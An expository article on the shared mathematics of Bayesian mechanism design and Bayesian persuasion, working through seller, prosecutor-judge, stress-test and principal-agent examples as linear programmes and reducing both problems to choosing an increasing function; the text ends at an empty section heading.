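# Bayesian mechanism design and Bayesian persuasion: the shared mathematics of designing incentives and designing information

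## Two ways to influence a decision: changing the rewards and changing the information

Mechanism design and information design are branches of economic theory that study how one party, the designer, can influence the decisions of others who have different information and their own aims. A mechanism designer sets the rules and payments under which the others choose, while an information designer takes these as given and decides what the others learn before choosing. Information design with a single listener is usually called Bayesian persuasion. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes the same division as one between providing incentives and influencing beliefs. "Bayesian" means that everyone involved reasons with probabilities and uses Bayes's rule to update them on new evidence.

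The designer sets the rule, and the agent is the party whose behaviour she wants to influence. In pricing examples, the designer is a seller and the agent is a buyer or bidder. In persuasion examples, they are a sender and a receiver.

### A seller and a buyer

A seller owns one good that is worth nothing to her. A single buyer knows what the good is worth to him. The seller knows only that his value lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely (a uniform distribution). She names a price p, take it or leave it. The buyer accepts if his value is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so her expected revenue is

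p × (1 − p).

Prices of 0.3 and 0.7 each bring in 0.21 on average. The best price is halfway between them, at 1/2, and brings in 1/4. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) has the same example on a scale from 0 to 100, with a price of 50 and revenue of 25. Its general theorem implies that no other selling procedure earns more on average from this buyer.

A seller who knew the buyer's value would charge him exactly that and collect 1/2 on average. Without that knowledge, her best procedure earns her 1/4 and leaves the buyer 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is lost because half the time the seller keeps the good, which she has no use for. Myerson explains that if the buyer got the good whenever he valued it at all, he would never report more than a tiny value, and the seller would earn nothing.

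An agent's *type* is whatever the agent privately knows, which here is the buyer's value. A type can be a matter of taste or of fact. In Myerson's illustration, a bidder for a painting may know how much he enjoys looking at it, or he may know whether it is an old master or a copy. The difference matters when there are several bidders, because learning that the painting is a copy would lower everyone's valuation, while learning one bidder's taste would not. The *common prior* is the probability distribution that everyone shares at the start, which here is uniform.

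A *mechanism* is a rule that turns agents' reports into allocations and payments. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to each collection of messages. Auctions and voting procedures fit this definition, and so does a posted price, where the buyer's two possible messages are "yes" and "no".

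### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard persuasion example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start with the same belief that innocence is more likely than guilt, so without further evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor cannot pay the judge or change what he wants, but she can choose the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. She must then report the full outcome by law, and the judge knows which investigation she chose and why. She can still raise the chance of a conviction on average, and the next section shows by how much.

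Guilt or innocence is the *state* here, an uncertain fact that affects payoffs and that the designer can release information about. The investigation is a *signal*, which in this literature means a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the probability of each message in each state, rather than a single message as in ordinary speech. A forensic test that always matches the guilty and sometimes matches the innocent is one signal with two messages, "match" and "no match".

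After receiving a message, the agent holds a *posterior belief*, his revised probabilities over the states. Often his decision depends on only one number from that belief, such as the *posterior mean*, the expected value of the state given the message. Suppose a buyer does not yet know his value for a product, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and he learns from a free trial only whether it is above or below 1/2. If it is above, his posterior belief is uniform between 1/2 and 1, and his posterior mean is 3/4. If it is below, his posterior mean is 1/4. A buyer who cares only about his average gain will pay up to his posterior mean, and nothing else about his belief affects his decision.

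The two messages are equally likely, and their posterior means average to 1/2, the buyer's prior mean. A signal can spread beliefs out, but their average always equals the prior, so a prosecutor who makes the judge more suspicious after some results must make him less suspicious after others.

### Fixing the rule before the facts are in

Both cases rest on the assumption that the designer chooses her rule before she learns the facts and sticks to it afterwards. Economists call this *commitment*.

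Suppose the buyer in the pricing example turns down the price of 1/2. The seller now knows that his value is below 1/2, and her best price for such a buyer is 1/4, so she would like to cut the price. But a buyer with value 0.6 who expects the cut gains 0.35 by waiting and only 0.1 by buying at once, so he waits. The seller can therefore earn the expected revenue of 1/4 only if buyers believe she won't lower the price. Similarly, if the prosecutor could hide an unfavorable laboratory result, the judge would treat every result he saw as one she had chosen to show him.

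The timing of the designer's commitment matters as much as the commitment itself. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) have the designer commit to a rule before the state and the agents' types are realized. Messages and actions follow. If a prosecutor already knew that the defendant was innocent and then picked a vague test, the judge could infer something from that choice. Economists have separate theories for senders who choose their words after learning the truth. Fixing the rule beforehand removes that complication. It also means that the designer never needs to learn the state. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who does not know what is wrong with a patient but can choose a diagnostic test, and therefore how precisely the patient's condition will be revealed.

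Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption that the sender can commit by citing cases where law or procedure binds her. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and apply it to every student. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge in a footnote that the courtroom example is imperfect, because a prosecutor does not fully control what evidence turns up. An unexpected witness may come forward, and she would have to report that too. They also prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as she would in any other communication game with the same receiver. The solution therefore gives an upper bound on what persuasion can achieve even where commitment fails, though a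 sender who cannot commit may do much worse.

### Asking for the type, recommending the action

A seller could invent endless procedures, with rounds of bidding, entry fees, lotteries and secret offers, far too many to search one by one. The *revelation principle* lets the designer, without loss, consider only direct mechanisms, in which she asks each agent for his type and each agent finds it best to answer truthfully.

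An example illustrates Myerson's proof, which takes a few lines. Two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and compete in a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays his own bid. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing his plan alone, each bids half his value. The outcomes are the same if each bidder instead tells a clerk his value and the clerk submits half of it as the bid, but the bidders now face a direct mechanism.

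A bidder gains nothing by lying to the clerk. If his value is 0.8 and he reports it truthfully, the clerk bids 0.4, and he wins with probability 0.8, for an expected gain of 0.32. If he reports 0.6 instead, the clerk bids 0.3, and he wins with probability 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.30. Any lie makes the clerk place a bid that the bidder could have made in the original auction and had already rejected. The requirement that no type gains by reporting another is the *truth-telling constraint*, or incentive compatibility.

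A similar result holds for persuasion. A sender could use reports of any length with any number of grades, but she loses nothing by only recommending actions. Suppose the prosecutor's laboratory grades its evidence from one to five and the judge convicts on a four or a five. If the laboratory instead reports "convict" for those two grades and "acquit" for the other three, the judge knows less but still follows the advice. If convicting was the best choice after a four and also after a five, it is still the best choice when he knows only that the grade was one of the two. The remaining requirement is the *obedience constraint*, under which an agent told to take an action must want to take it, given what the recommendation reveals. Dughmi and colleagues call a scheme that meets this constraint "persuasive".

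Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their result as closely analogous to the revelation principle, except that mechanism design takes the players' information as given, while in persuasion the designer chooses it. Messages also travel in opposite directions, from agent to designer in a direct mechanism and from designer to agent in persuasion. For that reason, some textbooks reserve the term "revelation principle" for mechanisms in which agents report. Bergemann and Morris follow Myerson in using it for both.

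The two forms can apply together. If the judge had private information, the designer could ask him for it and then make a recommendation that depended on his answer. She would have to deter him from lying, from disobeying, and from doing both by lying to get a particular recommendation and then ignoring it.

The revelation principle identifies what can happen in *some* equilibrium, but a mechanism with several agents may have others. The Nobel Prize account mentions double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids and some equilibria involve very little trade. A designer who relies on the principle therefore assumes that the agents will settle on the equilibrium she prefers. With a single agent, this assumption does little more than break ties in her favour.

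### How the two theories developed

Hurwicz introduced his definition of a mechanism in 1960 and incentive compatibility in 1972. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits five sets of researchers, including Myerson, with independently extending it to settings where agents know only the probabilities of one another's types. Myerson's 1981 paper used the principle to find the auction that earns a seller the most, and much of what follows uses its method. Hurwicz, Myerson and Eric Maskin shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

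Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces a Soviet tradition that ran parallel to the work of Western economists. V.N. Burkov began it in 1969 with the planning of organisations in mind. It had its own counterpart to the revelation principle, the "fair play principle", and in the early years neither school cited the other.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the mathematics of persuasion in a series of reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, some of them written with Richard Stearns. They studied a game that two players repeat many times when only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player wants to use what he knows, but doing so reveals it to the other player. The geometric construction that shows how much he should reveal is now used to solve persuasion problems. The reports circulated among a few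 specialists. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls learning of them in 1978 from another paper's references and getting copies only with a colleague's help. MIT Press published them as a book in 1995.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a theory of infinitely repeated games carries over to a single conversation because the informed player's early moves don't affect his long-run average payoff, so they serve only as signals. Their own paper was originally closer to Myerson's work than the published version suggests. The abstract of the 2009 draft of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) includes the phrases "a mechanism design approach" and "persuasion mechanism". The published abstract contains neither phrase, and the sender simply chooses a signal.

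Bergemann and Morris later made the connection explicit by placing information design inside a general framework that Myerson had set out in 1982. They treat it as the special case in which the designer has no control over outcomes but has information that the agents lack. In *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026) wrote both problems in the same mathematical form for a seller facing many buyers. In each problem, the designer chooses an increasing function to maximise a linear objective, and a similar condition limits which functions she may choose. They built on work by Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), which had brought that kind of condition to economists' attention.

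### What the designer has to settle first

Before applying these methods, a designer has to work out whether she can change the rules (for instance, who gets the good or which options are open), whether she can make or collect payments, and whether she can decide what people find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments. Dughmi and colleagues let the sender add a payment for following her recommendation. Bergemann and colleagues solve the seller's problem with the information fixed, with the mechanism fixed, and with the seller choosing both.

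What the buyer knows can greatly change the seller's revenue, even when the good and his tastes stay the same. In the earlier example, the buyer knew his value, which was uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller's revenue was 1/4. If he does not yet know his value and the seller controls whether he can find out, she can let him learn nothing. The good is then worth 1/2 to him on average, so she charges 1/2, he buys every time, and her revenue rises to 1/2.

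The designer also has to establish who knows what. If the agent has no private information, she only needs to give him a recommendation he is willing to follow. If he has some, Bergemann and Morris distinguish three cases: she can observe what he knows, she cannot observe it but can ask him, or she can do neither and must choose her advice without learning it. She can end up able to achieve less in each case than in the one before.

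An information design problem can be worth solving even when nobody controls the information. For example, an economist may want to know the most that a seller could earn from a given auction, whatever the bidders know about their own values. The economist can find this maximum by solving the problem as if someone were choosing what the bidders know to maximize the seller's revenue.

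## Writing both problems as linear programmes

A linear programme is the problem of choosing numbers to maximise a weighted sum of them, subject to limits (constraints) on other weighted sums. The revelation principle lets the designer consider only direct mechanisms or recommendations. Both of her problems are then linear programmes if there are finitely many types, states and actions. Standard software solves such programmes, and the examples below are small enough to solve by hand.

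### Selling to a buyer with two possible values

Suppose the buyer values the good at either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and only he knows which. The seller asks him. If he reports 1, he gets the good with probability q₁ and pays t₁ on average. If he reports 3, he gets it with probability q₃ and pays t₃. These four numbers are the variables, and the seller chooses them to maximise her expected revenue:

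½t₁ + ½t₃

There are two truth-telling constraints, one for each way of lying:

3q₃ − t₃ ≥ 3q₁ − t₁ (a buyer with value 3 does not gain by reporting 1)

q₁ − t₁ ≥ q₃ − t₃ (a buyer with value 1 does not gain by reporting 3)

The buyer can also walk away with nothing, so each type must expect a gain of at least zero. These are the *participation constraints*:

3q₃ − t₃ ≥ 0

q₁ − t₁ ≥ 0

Finally, q₁ and q₃ must lie between 0 and 1.

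The seller wants both payments as high as possible. A buyer with value 1 will pay at most q₁, so she sets t₁ = q₁. A buyer with value 3 could then report 1 and gain 3q₁ − q₁ = 2q₁, so she has to leave him at least that much, and the most she can charge him is t₃ = 3q₃ − 2q₁. Her revenue becomes

½q₁ + ½(3q₃ − 2q₁) = 1.5q₃ − 0.5q₁.

Revenue is largest, at 1.5, when q₃ = 1 and q₁ = 0. The payments are then t₃ = 3 and t₁ = 0, which amounts to posting a price of 3. A price of 1 would sell to everyone but bring in only 1. Giving the low-value buyer the good half the time would bring in 1.25.

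If the seller serves the low-value buyer, she earns 1 from him but must charge the high-value buyer 2 less. The two types are equally likely, so she does better by selling only to the high-value buyer. She would serve both if fewer than a third of buyers had the high value.

A constraint *binds* when it holds with equality and relaxing it would make the designer better off. The participation constraint binds for the buyer with value 1, and the truth-telling constraint binds for the buyer with value 3. The high-value buyer's participation constraint also holds with equality, but the seller could delete it without changing the solution, because a high-value buyer can report 1 and do at least as well as a buyer whose value is 1. The low-value buyer's truth-telling constraint is slack, because he would lose 2 by paying 3. A seller who knew the buyer's value would earn 2 on average, so the buyer's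 private information costs her 0.5.

The same pattern appears when both sides have private information. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), an owner values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 100 or 20, all with equal probability. A mediator might ask both for their values and, whenever a trade is worthwhile, set a price halfway between them. But an owner with value 0 would then expect a profit of 30 if he is honest and 45 if he claims 80. Among plans that treat the two sides alike, the best one lets an eager trader (an owner with value 0 or a buyer with value 100) deal with a reluctant one only 5/6 of the time, at a price that leaves the reluctant one no gain. As a result, a worthwhile trade fails in one in twelve meetings. The eager trader now expects a profit of 33.33 whether he lies or not. The participation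 constraints bind for reluctant traders, and the truth-telling constraints bind for eager ones.

With several agents, the designer can require that honesty be each agent's best choice on average over the others' types or, more strictly, that it be best whatever the others report. Novikov sets out both conditions. Myerson's plan meets only the weaker one. An owner with value 0 who learned that the buyer was eager would expect 66.67 from lying and 50 from honesty, so the mediator has to collect the reports separately.

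### Persuading the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge cares equally about both kinds of error, so he convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that ends in a recommendation to convict or to acquit. Her variables are g, the probability of "convict" when the defendant is guilty, and n, the probability of "convict" when he is innocent. She maximises the overall chance of a conviction:

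0.3g + 0.7n

For the judge to follow "convict", his posterior belief in guilt, 0.3g / (0.3g + 0.7n), must be at least 0.5. Multiplying out the fraction turns this into a linear constraint, and the same step works for "acquit":

0.3g ≥ 0.7n (the judge is willing to convict when told to)

0.7(1 − n) ≥ 0.3(1 − g) (the judge is willing to acquit when told to)

Both g and n must lie between 0 and 1.

Raising g adds convictions and makes the "convict" signal more believable, so the prosecutor sets g = 1. She then raises n until the first constraint binds, at 0.7n = 0.3, or n = 3/7. All the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent get a "convict" signal, so the chance of a conviction is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, compared with 0 under no investigation and 0.3 under a fully revealing one. The second constraint is slack because only the innocent get an "acquit" signal.

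The judge knows all this and still convicts, although half the people he convicts are innocent. He gets the verdict right 70% of the time, as often as he would by acquitting everyone. At a belief of 0.5 he is indifferent, and the solution assumes that he then convicts. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) use a prior of 1/3 and have the prosecutor flag just under half of the innocent, so the judge strictly prefers to convict. Dughmi and colleagues prove more generally that if slightly relaxing an obedience constraint would benefit the sender, the receiver is indifferent between following that recommendation and taking the alternative.

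In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) apply the same method to a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from running on a bank. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If the depositor stays, he gains y, a number between 0 and 1, when the bank is solvent and loses 1 when it is insolvent. Without further information, he therefore runs. The regulator's best stress test passes every solvent bank and fails an insolvent one with probability 1 − y. If y is 0.9, the test fails an insolvent bank 10% of the time, and the depositor stays 95% of the time.

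In general, the programme has one variable for each pair of a state and an action, and one obedience constraint for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative. Dughmi and Xu illustrate it with an investor who chooses between two stocks. Each stock is independently low, medium or high, with equal probability, and returns 0, slightly more than 1, or 2 in the short term. The investor cares only about these returns. His adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a medium stock and 0 for the others. She earns 1/3 on average whether she tells him everything or nothing. Her best scheme recommends the medium stock whenever there is exactly one and otherwise picks at random, which earns her 5/9. When exactly one stock is medium, the other is equally likely to be low or high. The investor can't tell which, so he does slightly better on average by following her recommendation.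 The programme grows quickly with the number of stocks, and ten such stocks would give 59,049 states.

### The constraints side by side

| | Selling to the buyer | Persuading the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | q₁, t₁, q₃, t₃ | g, n |
| Objective | ½t₁ + ½t₃ | 0.3g + 0.7n |
| Incentive constraints | 3q₃ − t₃ ≥ 3q₁ − t₁; q₁ − t₁ ≥ q₃ − t₃ | 0.3g ≥ 0.7n; 0.7(1 − n) ≥ 0.3(1 − g) |
| Participation constraints | 3q₃ − t₃ ≥ 0; q₁ − t₁ ≥ 0 | none |
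| Solution | q₃ = 1, t₃ = 3, q₁ = t₁ = 0 | g = 1, n = 3/7 |
| Value to the designer | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The buyer knows his value when he reports, so the probabilities ½ and ½ appear only in the seller's objective. If high-value buyers became rarer, the seller might prefer a different mechanism, but a single buyer would still report truthfully in exactly the same mechanisms. The prior does appear in the judge's constraints, because he doesn't know the state and has to average over it. If the prior probability of guilt fell to 0.2, an investigation that flagged 3/7 of the innocent would no longer persuade him to convict, because the signal "convict" would raise his belief in guilt to only about 0.37. Dughmi and Xu therefore treat incentive compatibility as a property of the scheme and the prior together.

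The buyer can refuse to deal and get zero. The judge must give a verdict, so his only alternative is to ignore the advice. The judge needs no participation constraint, because the obedience constraint already guarantees that the investigation does him no harm. If 0.3g ≥ 0.7n, his chance of a correct verdict, 0.3g + 0.7(1 − n), is at least the 0.7 he would get by always acquitting.

Payments let the seller offset a buyer's incentive to lie without changing who gets the good. The prosecutor has no payments to use, so she can make "convict" more convincing only by flagging fewer innocent people, which reduces the number of convictions. If she could also pay for obedience, large enough payments would make any scheme persuasive, as Dughmi and colleagues point out. Payments are less powerful in a sale, because adding the two truth-telling constraints together cancels the payments and leaves q₃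 ≥ q₁. No payments can therefore support a rule that gives the good more often to the buyer who values it less.

The two problems also differ in the constraints that tie their parts together. In the sale, a buyer with value 3 can take any offer the seller makes to a buyer with value 1. In persuasion, the posterior beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior. This requirement is enough to find the prosecutor's maximum. If "convict" occurs with probability c and the defendant is guilty in at least half of those cases, then at least 0.5c of all cases end with a guilty defendant convicted. The defendant is guilty in only 0.3 of all cases, so c is at most 0.6.

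### An agent who both reports and acts

An employee may know things that his employer doesn't and also do work that she can't watch. Economists call the problem of getting honest reports *adverse selection* and the problem of getting people to carry out hidden actions *moral hazard*. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, put both problems into one model and called the designer the "principal".

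*Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) restates the model as follows. Each agent has a type and chooses a private action. The principal can commit to an action of her own, such as a payment. In a direct mechanism, each agent secretly reports his type, and the principal then takes her action and privately recommends an action to each agent. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to report honestly and follow their recommendations. Myerson proved that the revelation principle still holds in this wider model.

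For a single agent, Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write the incentive constraint in one line. Let π(x, a | θ) be the probability that the principal takes action x and recommends a when the agent reports θ, and let V(x, a, θ) be his payoff if his true type is θ. For every true type θ and every report θ′,

Σ π(x, a | θ) V(x, a, θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a | θ′) max V(x, a′, θ),

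where the sums run over x and a, and the maximum is over the agent's possible actions a′. The left side is his payoff from honesty and obedience. The right side is his payoff from reporting θ′ and then doing whatever suits him best. Setting θ′ = θ gives the obedience constraint. If the agent has only one possible action, the line reduces to the truth-telling constraint, and if he has only one type, only obedience remains.

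The designer can replace a maximum, which is not a weighted sum, with a separate inequality for each way the agent might respond to recommendations. An agent who sees only a recommendation between two actions can respond in four ways: obey, always take the first action, always take the second, or do the opposite of what he is told.

The combined constraint is stronger than truth-telling and obedience imposed separately. Suppose a foundation wants farmers to plant a new crop where the land suits it. The crop earns a farmer 1 more than his old one on suitable land and 6 less on unsuitable land. The foundation can observe neither the land nor the planting. It pays 5 to farmers who report suitable land and advises them to switch, and it pays 2 to the rest and advises them not to. A farmer with unsuitable land has these options:

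| Report | Crop he plants | His gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Old, as advised | 2 |
| Honest | New, against advice | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| False | New, as advised | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| False | Old, against advice | 5 |

A farmer gains nothing by only lying or only disobeying, but he gains by doing both, which economists call a *double deviation*. Once the foundation includes it in the constraints for both types of farmer, the two payments have to be equal, because a farmer can collect either one and then plant what he likes.

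Gan and colleagues cover persuasion as well by letting x stand for the agent's posterior belief and requiring these beliefs to average to his prior. They also let the principal choose from a continuous range of actions, where Myerson had assumed a finite list. Their method finds the best mechanism in time that grows polynomially with the numbers of types and actions and the dimension of the principal's choice. If payments have no upper limit, an exact optimum may not exist, but the principal can get as close to optimal as she likes.

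### Recommendations to several agents

When several agents act, each one's best choice can depend on what the others do. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, separate the "basic game" (the actions, payoffs, states and common prior) from what the players know. The designer chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each combination of recommended actions in each state. If the players have types, the rule can depend on those too. The rule is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if no player, knowing his own type and recommendation, would gain by taking another action when the others follow their recommendations.

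For players with no information of their own, let ψ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, let σ(a | θ) be the probability of recommending the combination of actions a, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. For every action aᵢ that the designer might recommend to player i, and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ ψ(θ) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over these and over the states. With one player, this is the judge's obedience constraint. With several, each player also learns something from his recommendation about what the others are going to do.

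In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson illustrates the effect with a game that has no uncertain state, based on one of Robert Aumann's. Two players each choose whether to press or yield. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one presses, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both press, they get nothing. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than "both press", with equal probability, and tells each player only his own part. A player told to press knows that the other will yield, so he gets 5 by obeying and would get 4 by yielding. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to press or yield. He expects 2.5 whether he yields or presses, so he is willing to obey. Each player averages 3.33, compared with 3 if they toss a coin to decide who presses.

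The advice has to be private, because a player who knew the other was going to yield would press. In other games the designer does better with public messages. Bergemann and Morris find this in a bank run with two depositors, where each has more reason to run if the other does.

Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* is the special case with no types and no uncertain state. In Bergemann and Morris's version, recommendations can also depend on facts that the players wouldn't know even if they pooled their information. The definition needs no truth-telling constraint because the designer can observe the players' types. If she had to ask the players for their types, she would need Myerson's combined constraint.

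Bergemann and Morris prove that Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise when players have at least the information specified in the model. If the possible values and bids are finite in number, an economist can therefore find the upper limit on an auction's revenue by solving a single linear programme over all these equilibria. Bergemann and Morris explain that the economist can then work backwards from the solution to find the information that produces the best outcome.

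### Signs of a wrong set-up

Leaving out a constraint usually makes the answer too good. If the seller leaves out the participation constraints, she can raise both payments by the same amount without violating the truth-telling constraints, so her revenue has no limit and the software will report that there is no maximum. If she leaves out the truth-telling constraints instead, the solution gives a revenue of 2, with each type paying his full value, but a buyer with value 3 would report 1 and the seller would collect only 1.

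If the prosecutor leaves out the obedience constraints, the programme sets g = n = 1 and gives a conviction rate of 100%. But a message that is always sent leaves the judge's belief at 0.3, so he acquits everyone. The prosecutor can catch this error by computing the judge's posterior belief after each message and checking which action the judge would choose.

A missing constraint against double deviations is harder to notice, because the solution can pass separate tests for honesty and obedience, as the foundation's plan does. For every pair of a true type and a possible report, the designer has to work out the agent's total payoff when he chooses his best action after each recommendation, and compare it with what he gets by being honest and obedient.

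## Reducing each problem to the choice of one increasing function

The seller's programme had only four variables because the buyer had only two possible values. If his value can be any number between 0 and 1, she has to choose a probability and a payment for every value, and every pair of values brings its own truth-telling constraints. Two steps make this manageable. Truth-telling settles the payments once the seller has decided who gets the good, so she can drop them as variables. A comparison of areas then replaces all the limits on who can get it. The same kind of comparison describes what a signal can do to expected values, so in both problems the designer ends up choosing one increasing function. ("Increasing" here allows flat stretches.)

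### Values and allocations by rank

We can rank the possible buyers by value, from t = 0 for the lowest to t = 1 for the highest. The *quantile function* V(t) is the value of the buyer at rank t. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, V(t) = t. In the two-value example, V(t) is 1 for ranks below 1/2 and 3 for the rest. A seller facing a single buyer doesn't know the buyer's rank, and every rank is equally likely.

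A buyer may not know his own value exactly. Buyers are now ranked by their expected value after receiving their messages, and W(t) is the expected value of the buyer at rank t. Full information gives W = V, and no information makes W constant at the prior mean. Let X(t) be the probability that the buyer at rank t gets the good. When the seller has a stock of goods of different quality, Bergemann and colleagues also let X(t) be the expected quality of what the buyer gets.

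### How truth-telling fixes the buyer's surplus

Suppose the buyer at rank t pays p(t) on average. His surplus is

u(t) = W(t)X(t) − p(t).

If he poses as the buyer at a lower rank s, he gets the good with probability X(s) and pays p(s). The buyer at rank s gets u(s) from the same deal, and the buyer at rank t values it more by [W(t) − W(s)]X(s). Honesty is therefore best for him only if

u(t) − u(s) ≥ [W(t) − W(s)] X(s).

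The buyer at rank s must not want to pose as rank t either, which by the same reasoning requires

u(t) − u(s) ≤ [W(t) − W(s)] X(t).

Both inequalities can hold only if X(t) ≥ X(s) whenever W(t) > W(s), so X has to be increasing. This extends the condition q₃ ≥ q₁ from the two-value example. If s is close to t and X has no jump there, the two bounds nearly coincide, and surplus rises by X(t) for each unit by which W rises. Adding up these small rises gives the *envelope formula*:

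u(t) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵗ X(s) dW(s)

The seller has no reason to leave the lowest-ranked buyer any surplus, so she sets u(0) = 0. The payments are then p(t) = W(t)X(t) − u(t), and she only has X left to choose. She can choose any increasing X, because buyers then gain nothing by misreporting their rank. A buyer at rank t who poses as a lower rank s loses the sum of [X(r) − X(s)] dW(r) over the ranks r between s and t, and no term in that sum is negative because X is increasing. A similar sum shows that a buyer doesn't gain by posing as a higher rank.

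In any auction between two bidders with uniform values, if the higher value wins and a bidder with value 0 gains nothing, then X(t) = t and a bidder with value 0.8 has a surplus of ∫₀^0.8 s ds = 0.32. That equals his gain in the earlier sealed-bid auction, where the winner paid his own bid. He would also expect 0.32 if the winner paid the loser's bid, because he would win with probability 0.8 and pay 0.4 on average when he won.

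When there are gaps between possible values, truth-telling allows a range of differences in surplus between buyers. In the two-value example, the buyer with value 3 can get between 2q₁ and 2q₃ more surplus than the low-value buyer. The seller picks the smallest difference, 2q₁, and the revenue formula below assumes that she always picks the smallest.

### Revenue as a function of W and X

Any extra surplus that arises at rank s goes to every buyer ranked above s, and they make up a share 1 − s of all buyers. The average surplus is therefore

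∫₀¹ (1 − t) X(t) dW(t).

Revenue is the total value that buyers get from the good, ∫₀¹ W(t)X(t) dt, minus this surplus. Integration by parts simplifies the difference. The product (1 − t)W(t)X(t) starts at W(0)X(0) and ends at 0, and its total change is the sum of the changes due to each of its three factors:

−W(0)X(0) = −∫₀¹ W(t)X(t) dt + ∫₀¹ (1 − t)X(t) dW(t) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t)W(t) dX(t)

Rearranging gives

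revenue = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) W(t) dX(t) + X(0)W(0).

One can read this as a price list. Everyone buys the basic probability X(0) at a price of W(0) per unit. Each further increment dX(t) costs W(t) per unit, and the share 1 − t of buyers at or above rank t buy it. Under a posted price, X jumps from 0 to 1 at a single rank t, so revenue is (1 − t)W(t). For uniform values and a price p, this is p(1 − p). In the two-value example, the basic probability brings in q₁ and the jump at rank 1/2 brings in ½ × 3 × (q₃ − q₁), for a total of 1.5q₃ − 0.5q₁, as before.

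Bergemann and colleagues point out the symmetry between the two integrals. Exchanging W and X turns average surplus into revenue, provided that W(0) or X(0) is zero. Revenue is also linear in X when W is fixed and linear in W when X is fixed, but not in both together, since doubling both quadruples it. Linearity in W depends on working with ranks. When two bidders compete and the higher one wins, revenue is 2∫₀¹ (1 − t)W(t) dt, but written in terms of the distribution function of expected values, it contains that function's square.

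### What the seller can allocate

A seller with one good and N bidders can't give everyone a high chance of winning. Suppose the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution and the seller treats the bidders symmetrically. The efficient rule gives the good to the highest-ranked bidder, so a bidder at rank t wins with probability tᴺ⁻¹, the probability that his N − 1 rivals all rank below him.

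Economists compare other rules with this one using *majorization*, which Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya introduced in 1929. An increasing function f majorizes an increasing function g if the total areas under their graphs are equal and the area to the right of every point is at least as large under f as under g. If f meets the second condition, whether or not it meets the first, it *weakly majorizes* g.

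Border's theorem states that a symmetric, increasing rule X is feasible exactly when tᴺ⁻¹ weakly majorizes it, that is, when for every t

∫ₜ¹ X(s) ds ≤ ∫ₜ¹ sᴺ⁻¹ ds = (1 − tᴺ)/N.

Every rule must satisfy this condition because the winner can rank above t only if at least one bidder does, which happens with probability 1 − tᴺ. With N bidders, the probability that the winner ranks above t is N∫ₜ¹ X(s) ds. This is therefore at most 1 − tᴺ, and dividing by N gives the limit.

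The converse, that every rule within the limits is achievable, is much less obvious. Steven Matthews conjectured it in 1984, and Border (1991) proved it in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions*. Hart and Reny (2015) gave a simpler proof in *Implementation of Reduced Form Mechanisms* and restated the condition in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, the standard economic test of whether one gamble is riskier than another.

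With a single buyer, the limiting function equals 1 everywhere, so any increasing X with values between 0 and 1 is feasible. A seller with a stock of goods can sell lotteries over them or throw some away, but she can't make new ones. She therefore faces the same kind of condition, with the quality of her goods in rank order replacing tᴺ⁻¹. For example, if she has half as many identical goods as buyers, the limiting function is 0 below rank 1/2 and 1 above it.

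None of these limits depend on the buyers' values. If a rule gave the probability of winning for each value, rather than for each rank, its limits would change whenever buyers learned something new. Bergemann and colleagues say a main advantage of ranks is that a designer can vary the information and the mechanism independently.

### What a signal can do to expected values

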